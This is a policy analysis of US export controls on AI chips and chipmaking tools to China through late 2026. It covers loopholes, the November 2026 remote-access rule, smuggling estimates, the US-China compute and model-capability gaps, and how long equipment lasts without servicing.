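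The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) closed this gap by dropping the connection-speed test. Nvidia then designed the H20, with a TPP of about 2,400, to stay under the new limits. SemiAnalysis expected Nvidia to deliver more than 1 million H20s in 2024, worth about $12 billion. Nvidia reported another $4.6 billion of H20 sales in the quarter that ended in April 2025, when the US government began requiring a license. At $12,000 each, that would be roughly 380,000 more chips.

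Together these H20s have the processing power of about 210,000 H100s. They were more useful than that figure suggests, because running a trained model depends heavily on memory speed, and the H20's memory is faster than the H100's.

The early rules also left out HBM sold separately from a processor, so Chinese companies could buy it for their own chips. In August 2024 Reuters reported that Huawei, Baidu and others were stockpiling Samsung's HBM because they expected the United States to restrict it. BIS restricted it four months later, in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), so the companies had at least four months to stockpile.

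The oldest gap, remote access to computing power, predates the chip controls. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* that BIS concluded in 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, and reaffirmed this in 2014. A Chinese company that could not import an H100 could therefore rent one in another country. Rented chips are harder to count than sold ones because a data center can serve customers from several countries and change customers at any time.

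### Where the months went

US law requires very little of this delay. Export control rules are exempt from the usual requirements to publish a proposal, invite comments and wait before a rule takes effect, as BIS noted in *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026). BIS can put a rule into force first and ask for comments afterward.

Officials can't have needed long to find some of the gaps. Nvidia announced the A800 publicly, so anyone could see that gap for more than 11 of the 12.5 months it lasted. The remote-access gap followed from BIS's own opinions, and by 2025 Representative Michael Lawler had introduced a bill to close it, according to *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (Tang, 2026). Gaps in enforcement take longer to find, because investigators have to trace chips through resellers and data centers.

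Drafting takes some of the time, because a new threshold has to cover the chips that worry officials without covering ordinary ones, and chip designers will immediately look for what it still permits. Companies' comments add to the work even when BIS collects them after a rule takes effect. In October 2023, BIS closed gaps in its 2022 rule and also answered a year's worth of comments on it.

Agreement between agencies can take longer still. In May 2025 BIS said it would replace an earlier rule on worldwide access to AI chips, but it had not done so by June 2026, according to Reuters' *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek*. In August, officials were reportedly preparing to show industry a draft, perhaps as soon as September (Tom's Hardware's *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers*). They were finishing the text by about November 12, according to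 The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule*. BIS issued the rule on November 16. Nvidia's chief executive had resigned days earlier, after scrutiny of his ties to a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that US officials suspected of diverting chips to China.

In its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), BIS described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. BIS normally writes these rules itself, so this strange announcement suggests that people outside the Commerce Department forced the decision. Officials had a draft by late summer, so the scandal probably shortened the argument over whether to issue the rule more than it shortened the drafting.

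Allies delayed controls on chips less than controls on chipmaking machines. The Netherlands and Japan adopted their machine controls months after the United States did, but American technology is so common in AI chips and memory that BIS could use the foreign direct product rule to restrict Samsung's sales without waiting for South Korea to pass a law.

After a rule takes effect, BIS still has to decide on license applications and catch violators. Granting licenses too freely can undo much of a rule's effect, as SMIC's equipment purchases suggest. The Department of Justice (2026) counted 17 people charged in six investigations into smuggling billions of dollars' worth of chips. Such cases may deter other smugglers, but the chips may already be running in a data center by the time anyone is arrested.

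### The remote-access rule of November 19, 2026

The rule took effect the day it was published, three days after BIS released the text. It requires a license to send advanced AI chips anywhere in the world if the seller knows they will go to a data center that provides "significant" computing power to certain companies. These companies have their headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, including China.

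"Significant" means more than 12 million units of TPP in total, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's briefing. An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so the threshold in H100s is:

989 × 16 = 15,824 TPP per H100

12,000,000 / 15,824 ≈ 758 H100s

About 760 H100s would have cost around $24 million in 2025. This is a low threshold compared with the thousands of chips that Baker and colleagues call large-scale computing. BIS also adds up the computing power of networked data centers that operate as one, so an operator can't avoid the rule just by splitting a large system between linked buildings.

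The rule gives existing business more time. Data centers that already provided this much computing power to the companies the rule covers have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license. Qualifying shipments already on their way have 30 days, until December 19, 2026. The public can comment until January 19, 2027.

So a Chinese developer that was renting chips when the rule appeared may keep them for another three months, which could be long enough to finish a training run. An operator that misses the deadline would "face future export restrictions", as Morrison Foerster quotes the rule. That threat should matter more to a company that wants to buy Nvidia's next chips than to one that needs only the chips it has. BIS also made claims about whether some earlier rentals were legal. Morrison Foerster calls those claims contestable, so operators may disagree about what they can safely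 continue.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) also now requires sellers to get a license to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion. Shipments to US-headquartered companies in those countries are exempt if the seller meets reporting requirements. Data centers, chip factories and exporters must check who owns or controls their customers. BIS also threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter export controls.

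One exception covers commercial recommender systems, such as the software that chooses posts for a social media feed. BIS considers these systems less of a security threat than training advanced models, but someone has to verify that a customer is using the chips for recommendations.

### Rules that Washington suspended or withdrew

A gap can reopen, and a rule can be withdrawn before anyone has to comply with it. The Biden administration published the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule, on January 15, five days before leaving office. It would have created a worldwide licensing system for AI chips. According to the Bureau, exporters had 120 days to comply with most of the rule and a year for the rest.

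The 120 days would have ended on May 15. On May 13 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, though it did not formally rescind the rule until the remote-access rule of November 2026. The long grace period had given companies time to prepare, but it also gave opponents time to stop the rule before it had any effect.

Until September 2025, a company on the Entity List could keep buying through a subsidiary that was not listed. BIS then issued the Affiliates Rule, which extended the restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones. The rule was in force for about six weeks before BIS suspended it for a year from November 10, 2025 (Federal Register, 2025), as part of a trade truce in which China suspended new controls on rare earths. In November 2026, BIS extended the suspension to January 10, 2027.

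The government also reversed itself on specific chips. In July 2025, three months after stopping H20 sales, it told Nvidia it would license them. In January 2026 it eased its policy on the H200, which has the same TPP as the H100 and more than six times that of the H20. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials would consider applications case by case instead of presuming they should refuse.

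Additions to the Entity List stalled for similar reasons. In June 2026 Reuters reported that an interagency committee had already approved adding DeepSeek, the memory maker CXMT and more than 100 other companies, but the Commerce Department had not put them on the list. The department had published no additions since October 2025, the longest pause in more than a decade. People familiar with the matter told Reuters that the head of BIS wanted to avoid escalating tensions with China.

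Megaspeed's case also took a long time, though it did end in a listing. The Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for sales records, and in June its agents visited Megaspeed with Singaporean officials and interviewed its chief executive. *US blacklists Megaspeed* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that BIS added the company and six others to the Entity List on November 23, 2026. That was about 17 months after the visit.

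Some of that time may have gone into gathering evidence, since the Justice Department was running a criminal investigation. But BIS did not need proof of a crime. It listed the companies because of a "significant risk" of diversion, without stating that any had occurred, as Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) points out. Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing.

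The delay also had political causes. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent complained publicly that other departments had pushed for the listing while "Commerce had the pen", according to *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026). President Trump defended the commerce secretary as careful not to upset China. The week before the listing, Senator Pete Ricketts had proposed a law that would have given the Commerce Department 30 days to decide.

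Nvidia had put Megaspeed on its own "no sell" list in June 2025, so the wait for a government listing probably mattered most for purchases from other sellers. It is also unclear how much the listing restricts. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, noticed that BIS had left out a footnote it often uses to cover foreign-made goods, and questioned whether the listing could block AI chip sales at all. BIS disagreed, saying its existing rules already cover AI chips made abroad.

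### Measures that took effect at once

Once the government has decided what to restrict, it can act much faster. BIS can tell a single company by letter that it needs a license from that day on, without publishing a rule. It did this to Nvidia on August 26, 2022, for sales of the A100 and H100 to China and Russia, six weeks before the first chip rule. The revised rule of October 2023 was due to take effect a month after its release, but on October 23 the government told Nvidia that it applied immediately to the A800 and H800. The government also stopped sales of the H20 by letter in April 2025.

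According to Reuters, BIS ordered TSMC in November 2024 to stop shipping certain advanced chips to Chinese customers from November 11. TSMC had found the month before that its chips had reached Huawei. A general rule for chip factories followed in January 2025.

The controls on Russia show that a broad rule can be just as quick. BIS issued and enforced its main rule on February 24, 2022, the day Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. American officials had spent months preparing the rule and consulting allies while Russian troops gathered at the border, and they had finished much of the drafting and negotiation before the invasion.

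Letters work well for AI chips because few companies design and make them. A government could stop most new shipments by writing to Nvidia, its main competitors and TSMC. But a letter binds only the company that receives it, so one to Nvidia could not have made a data center in Malaysia stop renting its H100s to a Chinese developer.

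## How long did the chip controls take to affect Chinese AI developers?

Renting chips abroad was one of several ways Chinese AI developers kept training competitive models after the first general US chip rule of October 2022. The controls still left them short of computing power. By mid-2024, less than two years later, some Chinese buyers were paying smugglers far above the normal price for chips. But in late 2026 the best Chinese models trailed the best American ones by roughly three to seven months, about the same as before or slightly less.

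### DeepSeek's legal chips

DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024 and R1, which reasons through problems step by step, in January 2025. In February 2025, 28 months after the chip controls began, R1 briefly matched the best American model, according to Stanford University's AI Index, as reported in Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* (2026).

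DeepSeek did this with chips it could buy legally. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) notes that both models relied on Nvidia's H800. The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire* credits DeepSeek's results partly to careful management of data traffic between the chips, the H800's weak point.

V3 came out 14 months after the United States banned the H800, but the ban didn't affect chips already in use. R1's success is therefore better evidence of the gap in the 2022 rule than of a general failure of chip controls.

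New chips also kept arriving legally. Blablová and Rahman cite estimates that Nvidia delivered about a million chips to China in 2024, five times the number of Ascend 910Bs that Huawei reportedly made that year.

### The first signs of shortage

The earliest good evidence of a shortage comes from press investigations of the black market, which Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) collects. In July 2024 the Wall Street Journal counted more than 70 distributors of restricted chips. The next month the New York Times found nearly 100 shops that claimed to sell them, and one vendor said companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time.

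In one reported deal, buyers paid $103 million for chips with a manufacturer's price of about $50 million. Part of the premium compensates the smuggler for risk, but buyers wouldn't pay double if they could get equally good chips legally. At that price, a developer with a fixed budget gets about half as many chips. So the controls were probably reducing some developers' computing power within 21 months of the first rule.

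By late 2026, the leading developers showed much clearer signs of trouble. In *Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026), an analyst at the bank Maybank said that SMIC was running at 98% of capacity and that buyers such as DeepSeek were waiting more than a year for the latest chips. The developer Z.ai missed its planned November 2026 release of its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

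However, the Z.ai delay is weak evidence about the effect of the chip controls, because a person familiar with the matter blamed it partly on safeguards that kept Z.ai from learning from American models. Z.ai also released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, on November 23.

The Chinese government caused some of the shortage itself, so blaming US controls for all of it would overstate the damage they did. After the United States agreed in July 2025 to license Nvidia's H20 chip again, China restricted imports of it. More recently, according to Kok and colleagues, the Chinese government withheld approval for a shipment of about 600,000 H200s from Hong Kong, or roughly 600,000 H100-equivalents.

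### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China through the end of 2025, or roughly a third of the country's AI computing power. The estimate is very uncertain, with a 90% confidence range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is only slightly more than the H200 shipment that the Chinese government held up.

Epoch AI estimated the number of smuggled chips in two ways and blended the results. The first method added up the alleged cases of diverted or missing chips, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, then adjusted the total for false allegations and undetected smuggling. The adjustment for undetected smuggling matters more, and it is partly guesswork. Epoch AI's central assumption is that investigators and journalists have found 25% of the smuggling, but it considers anything from 10% to 80% plausible. This method gave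 a median of about 530,000. The second method multiplied the number of black-market vendors by the number of chips each one sells, and gave about 700,000.

Smuggling roughly tripled, from an estimated 159,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 to 480,000 in 2025. Epoch AI thinks the growth was partly a response to tighter controls, which made smuggling more profitable.

SemiAnalysis's *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) gives a higher figure, reporting that more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. At the rate Koopmanschap and Barten use, about 10,000 H100-equivalents for every 10 megawatts, that would be 1.5 million H100-equivalents, close to the top of Epoch AI's range. The two figures may be more compatible than they look, because SemiAnalysis published its figure almost a year after the period Epoch AI's estimate covers. The conversion is also rough,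 since newer chips do more computing per watt.

Both groups also found evidence in public trade records. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Nanos and colleagues found that the server imports China reports from Taiwan are worth 75 times the server exports Taiwan reports to China.

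A mismatch like this can have an innocent cause. China records where a server was made, while Taiwan records where it was shipped, so a server that passes through Malaysia appears in only one of the two counts. Ordinary servers are also legal to sell to China. But Nanos and colleagues think many of the servers behind the mismatch were AI servers, because those arriving from Malaysia and Indonesia had an average price of $350,000 to $450,000, far too much for ordinary servers.

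The trade records and the criminal cases support the claim that AI chips are being diverted to China, though the quantity is still uncertain. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told lawmakers, "It's happening." Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, long maintained that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", according to Quartz's *Restricted Nvidia AI chips worth $1 billion were reportedly smuggled into China*.

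### Rented chips

Remote access became more popular after the United States cracked down on smuggling in late 2025, according to *AI* (Parekh, 2026), a newsletter post that summarizes reporting by The Information. It was especially important for Moonshot AI, a startup that got the vast majority of its Nvidia computing power from data centers outside China. Moonshot used the chips in those data centers to train Kimi K3, its main model of summer 2026.

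Sigrid Wang of the advisory firm Hutong Research told Kok and colleagues that overseas data centers supplied about 30% of the AI computing power available to Chinese firms, a share that was likely to grow. Before the November 2026 rule, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, expected the overseas supply to rise from about 1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026 to 2.8 million a year later. If the rule works, most of its effect in 2027 could come from preventing that growth.

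### The gap in computing power

The most useful estimates of the gap come from Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026. It compares all the AI computing power installed in the United States with all that is available to Chinese firms. It projects that the American total will be 6 times the Chinese one in 2027 without stronger enforcement, or 12 times if the United States robustly enforces its controls on smuggling and remote access and withdraws the licenses for H200 sales.

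If the American total is the same in both cases, Chinese firms would have half as much computing power in 2027 as they would without the enforcement. That would be substantial damage within about a year, but the projection depends on enforcement that hasn't happened yet.

Remote access could explain only part of the difference. If Chinese firms lost 30% of their computing power and nothing else changed, a 6-fold gap would widen to about 8.6-fold. For the gap to reach 12-fold, the United States would also have to stop smuggling and legal sales, or prevent the growth in rented chips that the Institute for Progress expected.

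The table compares this scenario with one in which the United States lets Chinese firms rent chips only through large American cloud companies. The 2030 figures are ranges because they depend on how many chips China can make.

| US policy | US lead in 2027 | US lead in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Robust enforcement | 12 times | 5 to 17 times |
| Chinese firms rent from American cloud companies | 7 times | 3 to 5 times |

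In the second scenario, the 2027 lead is slightly larger than the sixfold lead Rhodium expects without stronger enforcement, probably because Rhodium assumes the United States would stop the smuggling and the unregulated rentals in either case.

Epoch AI similarly estimates that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips China made itself. This 7-fold difference leaves out the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Chinese data centers also tend to be smaller. One that Huawei built in Inner Mongolia with its own chips has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

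### The gap in capability

The gap between the models themselves is much smaller. Epoch AI combines many tests into one index of general ability and measures how long Chinese models take to match American ones on it. Epoch AI also compares open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed ones. This is a reasonable stand-in for comparing China with the United States, since the strongest open-weight models are mostly Chinese. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* includes a similar comparison of hacking skills. The last row of the table is an estimate that DeepSeek researchers reportedly made in internal discussions, according to Parekh.

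| Comparison | Period | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese and American models, general ability | 2023 to late 2025 | 7 on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| Open-weight and closed models, general ability | Since January 2026 | 4 on average |
| Open-weight and closed models, hacking skills | October 2026 | 6 to 7 |
| DeepSeek researchers' estimate | October 2026 | 3 to 6 |

These figures don't show the gap widening since 2023, and it may have narrowed. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reports one of the shorter gaps. A Moonshot model took 93 days to reach a level first associated with an American model, but it was still 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models on another index.

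Other analysts express the gap as a percentage of test scores. Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6% in June 2026, down from an average of 10 to 15% over the previous year, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October the state-run China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at about 3%. Stanford's index showed the US ahead by 2.7% in March and described the gap as effectively closed.

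A small percentage gap in test scores can still represent several months of work, and the size of the gap depends heavily on the test. British and American government researchers tested Kimi K3's hacking ability in July 2026. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes one test, which measured whether a model could turn a known software flaw into a working attack. K3 scored 32.2% overall, while the top American models averaged 76.2%, according to Shen's *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026). These scores are hard to reconcile with the claim that the gap has effectively closed.

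So four years of chip controls had not visibly widened the gap in capability. Chinese developers might have caught up completely if they had been able to buy any chip. That lost progress would count as damage, but nobody can measure it directly.

### How models stayed close with fewer chips

New AI computing capacity worldwide doubles about every nine months, according to Epoch AI. If the American total grows at the same rate, it was a sixth of its present size about 23 months ago. Chinese firms would therefore be almost two years behind in computing power, or about 32 months behind if the gap is 12-fold, even though their models are only a few months behind.

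One reason is that several developers share the American lead in chips, and each divides its share among experiments, training runs and customers. Chinese developers probably have less paid demand to meet. Epoch AI found that the six leading Chinese AI companies earn about a tenth of the AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic combined. To stay close, a Chinese developer needs enough chips for one good training run, even if China as a whole has far fewer than the United States.

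Developers who follow also spend less than those who lead, because they can skip many of the failed experiments that the leader paid for. Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, told The Cipher Brief that DeepSeek's strategy was "essentially adapting the achievements of others for your own purposes". Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) adds that developers increasingly improve models through better algorithms and design, which chip export controls don't restrict.

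The controls may have encouraged this kind of work. Jin and colleagues found that after 2022, Chinese research shifted toward methods that save computing power, such as compressing models. Around major US policy announcements, Chinese programmers also began making many more copies of open-source language-model code to build on. The increase among American programmers was much smaller. The timing is consistent with the controls having caused these changes, but doesn't prove that they did.

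Efficiency alone can't explain why the gap stayed small, because American companies can use the same methods on more chips. Chinese developers have also benefited from distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a more capable one. This lets them benefit from computing that the stronger model's developer has already paid for. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) reported that Chinese developers were using distillation more widely and that this could undercut the chip controls.

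OpenAI and Anthropic began policing distillation much more aggressively in September 2026. According to Parekh, Chinese researchers say that the companies' models now put a statistical fingerprint in their text and give worse answers to suspicious accounts. Moonshot reportedly responded by turning to Google's and Meta's models (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*).

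DeepSeek's researchers estimated that the capability gap, then three to six months, could grow to nine months if distillation became impossible. They therefore seem to think distillation is worth three to six months of progress. If so, restricting access to the model answers used for distillation would affect the gap about as much, at least in the short run, as anything the chip controls had done by then.

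Finally, a newly released model reflects the chips its developer had months earlier, while planning and training it. A shortage that began in late 2026 would barely affect models released that autumn.

### Reactions to the November 2026 rule

Companies reacted within days of the remote-access rule's release on November 16, 2026. The table separates what they did from what they said might happen. Kok and colleagues reported the reactions of Tencent, Alibaba, the lenders and the server makers.

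| Date | Company | Reaction | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 17 | Nvidia | Announced that it was halting all sales to China | Action |
| November 18 | Tencent | Said a future Hunyuan model could take longer to develop | Warning |
| November 19 | Alibaba | Said it could scale back its long-term target for data centers | Warning |
| By November 25 | Lenders | Paused work on a $480 million loan for a Malaysian data center that would serve ByteDance | Action |
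| By November 25 | At least two server makers | Suspended deliveries to customers in Southeast Asia | Action |
| By November 26 | Moonshot | Expected major releases to come every 12 months or more, instead of every six, if it lost all overseas chips | Warning |
| By November 29 | Moonshot | Had scrapped a $150 million deal to use Nvidia chips in Indonesia | Action |

Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said of the rule, "It sets everyone back in China." Tencent and Alibaba had reasons to prepare investors for bad news, but neither said that the rule had already delayed a model.

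The actions are better evidence, but they mostly affect chips that Chinese developers had hoped to use later. Because the rule has a 90-day grace period, many developers could still be using chips they rented before it. Rental prices are one of the few early measurements. Renting Nvidia's B300, a recent AI chip, cost $7.72 an hour at the end of October and $7.19 on November 24, according to a price index cited by The Business Times. The 7% fall is consistent with a loss of Chinese customers, and Asian data centers were already approaching American customers to replace them. But more than half of the period came before the rule, so other causes are possible.

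Moonshot's forecast of the damage, which comes from people familiar with the matter, is the most specific one. It also suggests that Moonshot expects to find substitutes, because losing the vast majority of its Nvidia chips and replacing none of them would make the same training run take several times as long, not twice as long. Moonshot released K3 in July 2026, so on its usual schedule the next major model would be due around January 2027. A delay wouldn't be visible until then, at least six weeks after the rule.

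Z.ai had hoped to finish training GLM-5.5 and release it by the end of 2026. The person familiar with its plans said the rule could push the launch into the first quarter of 2027 or later. If it does, the rule will have delayed a flagship model within a few months, although its effect will be hard to separate from that of the distillation safeguards.

Even in China's state-run Global Times, the telecom analyst Xiang Ligang said that the gap between the top models "could persist for quite some time" because large training clusters are so expensive (Tao, 2026, *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*). Other analysts in the article were more hopeful about running existing models, which Chinese chips can already do in many cases.

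### Jensen Huang's argument

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has been one of the most prominent opponents of tighter controls. According to Rhodium Group, the argument is that more restrictions would only make China self-reliant sooner, and the United States would lose the chance to keep it dependent on American computing power. Nvidia has a commercial interest in this view, but others share parts of it. After DeepSeek released R1, Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* argued that the controls might be speeding up Chinese progress by forcing engineers to do more with less computing power.

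Anthropic and many supporters of tighter controls reply that waiting is too risky for the United States. They expect AI to be able to build its own successors soon, perhaps within months, and think the American lead in computing power will matter most during that time. They also argue that the United States can slow its development safely only if China slows down too.

When China was allowed to buy H200s, its government held them up and urged companies to use domestic chips. This casts doubt on part of Huang's argument, since more American sales would not necessarily have kept China dependent. But the November rule does seem to have strengthened the push for self-reliance. Kok and colleagues report that Chinese firms once saw domestic chips as a backup plan and now treat them as a priority.

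That priority will take a long time to achieve. Nvidia still had 55% of China's AI chip market in 2025. Huawei's output is already tiny next to Nvidia's, and Epoch AI estimates that it could fall to around 1% of Nvidia's by 2028 if Huawei can't get foreign memory. Tighter controls could therefore deprive Chinese developers of a lot of computing power for several years, even if the controls also make Chinese chipmakers more determined.

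Dependence makes it easier for a government to deny technology later, because it can only cut off what the target still gets from abroad. If Chinese developers rented their chips from American cloud companies, the United States could end their access quickly. But Rhodium projects that under this approach the American lead would shrink to between 3 and 5 times by 2030. The lead would be smallest if China also made large numbers of its own chips, which American cloud companies could not switch off.

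## How long does equipment keep working without spare parts and servicing?

Chips and machines that a country already owns are much harder to take away than rented ones. The maker can stop sending engineers, spare parts and software, but then it has to wait for the equipment to fail, and so far that wait has been long. US rules have kept American engineers out of China's advanced chip factories since October 2022, but the factories are still producing. Russian airlines lost the support of Boeing and Airbus in March 2022 and are still flying.

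### How attrition works

When a part wears out, the owner replaces it from stock. When the stock runs out, the owner takes the part from a machine that is already broken or idle. Eventually those machines have no usable parts of that kind left, so the next machine to break stays broken and output falls.

If every working machine is equally likely to fail for good at any time, and nobody replaces the failed ones, a simple formula gives the share that remains:

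share still working = exp(−f t)

Here f is the yearly failure rate, t is the time in years and exp is the exponential function.

| Yearly failure rate | After 100 days | After 1 year | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | 98% | 91% | 76% |
| 20% | 95% | 82% | 55% |
| 100% | 76% | 37% | 5% |
| 300% | 44% | 5% | under 0.1% |

At an annual failure rate of 100%, a machine lasts one year on average, so some fail in the first month and others last much longer than a year.

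Spare machines delay the decline. If the owner has enough to replace a share s of the installed base, and a share f fails each year, the spares cover every failure for s/f years, and the formula applies only after that. With spares for 5% of the machines and an annual failure rate of 9%, the delay is almost seven months.

Stripping broken machines for parts slows the decline. If each machine the owner gives up on yields enough parts to repair three others, only one failure in four removes a machine for good, so a failure rate of 20% leads to a permanent loss rate of 5%. But this works only if the machines break in different ways. If the same laser wears out in all of them, the broken machines can't supply working replacements.

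Old equipment tends to fail more often than the constant rate in the formula assumes. Output can also fall faster than the share of working machines, because a production line needs every type of machine. A chip factory with 95% of its machines running would make no chips if the broken 5% included all its lithography machines.

### Who may service Chinese chip factories

Chipmaking machines need constant servicing. According to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, ASML and the Japanese toolmaker Tokyo Electron keep full-time staff at their customers' factories to calibrate machines, do preventive maintenance and swap parts. One of the parts they swap in deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography machines is the laser light source, which wears out with use. Cymer, which ASML owns, and Japan's Gigaphoton dominate the supply of these light sources.

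Toolmakers also sell expertise. CSIS found that before October 2022 they could help Chinese customers plan advanced factories, install and repair equipment, and solve production problems. Some did contract research on advanced manufacturing processes.

The three main supplier countries now have different rules on servicing. American companies such as Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA may not service machines in advanced Chinese factories, though in late 2024 they could still support older production lines. The Netherlands and Japan let their companies service machines in advanced factories, even machines they could no longer sell there. *China is squeezing more life out of ASML's older DUV tools*, from Tom's Hardware, reports that ASML may do basic maintenance but faces restrictions on upgrades that would significantly improve performance.

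The flash memory maker YMTC is a useful test of the American ban because it depended heavily on American machines. By Fuller's figures, Lam and Applied Materials supplied about 57% of its etching equipment in 2021. Four years after the rules changed, YMTC is building a third plant in Wuhan and wants to start production there in 2027. Three people told Nikkei Asia that the company had largely overcome the controls by finding ways to make memory with less advanced machines, according to KrASIA's *China's CXMT and YMTC to massively expand memory output amid global crunch*.

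The loss of American engineers did not close YMTC's factories or push SMIC back to older chips. But YMTC could still get help from Dutch and Japanese engineers, and Chinese toolmakers are fairly strong in etching, so we can't infer from its experience what would happen if ASML's engineers left too.

### A wider servicing ban

The MATCH Act, introduced in Congress in April 2026, would give allies 150 days to match American restrictions on selling and servicing chipmaking machines. If they did not, the Commerce Department would have to apply American controls to their companies' equipment, according to *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026).

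A bill in the U.S. Congress originally called for allied governments to require licenses for servicing certain Chinese factories, "with a licensing policy of denial". *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that under a later, softened version, companies such as ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines but would not face an outright ban. The effect would depend on how many licenses officials granted, and after October 2022 they granted many for equipment.

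The timing is also uncertain. In early December, congressional leaders were adding the MATCH Act to the annual defense act and expected a final vote before the year-end recess (葉, *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝*, 2026). On December 8, *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (IO+, 2026) reported that the bill might be delayed until 2027. Germany, France and three other EU countries back the Dutch government's opposition to it (Xinhua, *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill*, 2026). If the bill passed, allies would still have about five months to act before the United States did.

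Estimates of the damage after that vary widely. ChinaTalk reports that some experts think all machines that depend on ASML and Tokyo Electron would stop working within a year. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that endorses the bill, argues that the combined restrictions on sales and servicing could make Huawei's existing lithography machines obsolete within a few years.

Under the formula, losing 95% of the machines in one year requires a failure rate of about 300% a year. Machines would have to run for only about four months, on average, before breaking down in a way that nobody in China could fix. Losing 95% in three years requires a rate of about 100% a year.

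ChinaTalk gives good reasons to expect slower attrition. Most of the engineers who service these machines in China are local hires or work for subcontractors, so they would probably stay and do the same work for more money. Unauthorized suppliers already sell many spare parts. But according to ChinaTalk, nobody knows whether anyone could replace the parts that only a few companies make well.

Beijing RSLaser, for example, makes lasers for older Chinese lithography machines and might be able to supply replacements for the ones in ASML's machines. But Lin Qingyuan, an analyst at the research firm Bernstein, told the Financial Times that "having one that works very stably at such high power is difficult", according to TNW's *China’s answer to ASML runs on Zeiss lenses, Financial Times reports*. A weaker laser might keep a machine running but slow it down or spoil more chips, and the formula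 doesn't count either as a failure.

China can't yet replace whole lithography machines in large numbers. The Shanghai toolmaker Yuliangsheng was due to produce 12 DUV machines by the end of 2026, according to TrendForce's *Huawei Reportedly Backs China’s DUV Drive, with 12 Systems Targeted by End-2026* (2026). A state-led effort planned five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027, according to another report. ASML shipped 131 machines of a comparable type worldwide in 2025, according to *China's chip tool push shows ASML caught in US-China squeeze* (Sterling).

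Chinese lithography machines also depend on foreign parts. Yuliangsheng reportedly uses lenses from the German company Zeiss, although Zeiss says it sells lithography lenses only to ASML. SMIC and other chipmakers are testing the Chinese machines but still use ASML's for production. ChinaTalk is generally skeptical of a servicing ban but therefore makes an exception for lithography. If the ASML machines stopped working, China might be unable to make advanced chips for some years.

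### Three years of machines, not of spare parts

In September 2026, news reports said Chinese chipmakers had a three-year stock of ASML machines. The original claim was too narrow to show that they were protected against a servicing ban for three years.

The Financial Times reported that two memory makers, CXMT and YMTC, had bought enough DUV machines to cover three years of expansion, according to TNW and 自由時報's *中國國產DUV還沒問世！兩大廠商驚曝囤積ASML曝光機三年用量* (2026). The stock would let the two companies keep adding capacity for three years if ASML stopped selling to them. The three-year figure doesn't measure how long the machines already in their factories would run without ASML's help, and it doesn't cover SMIC, which makes processors.

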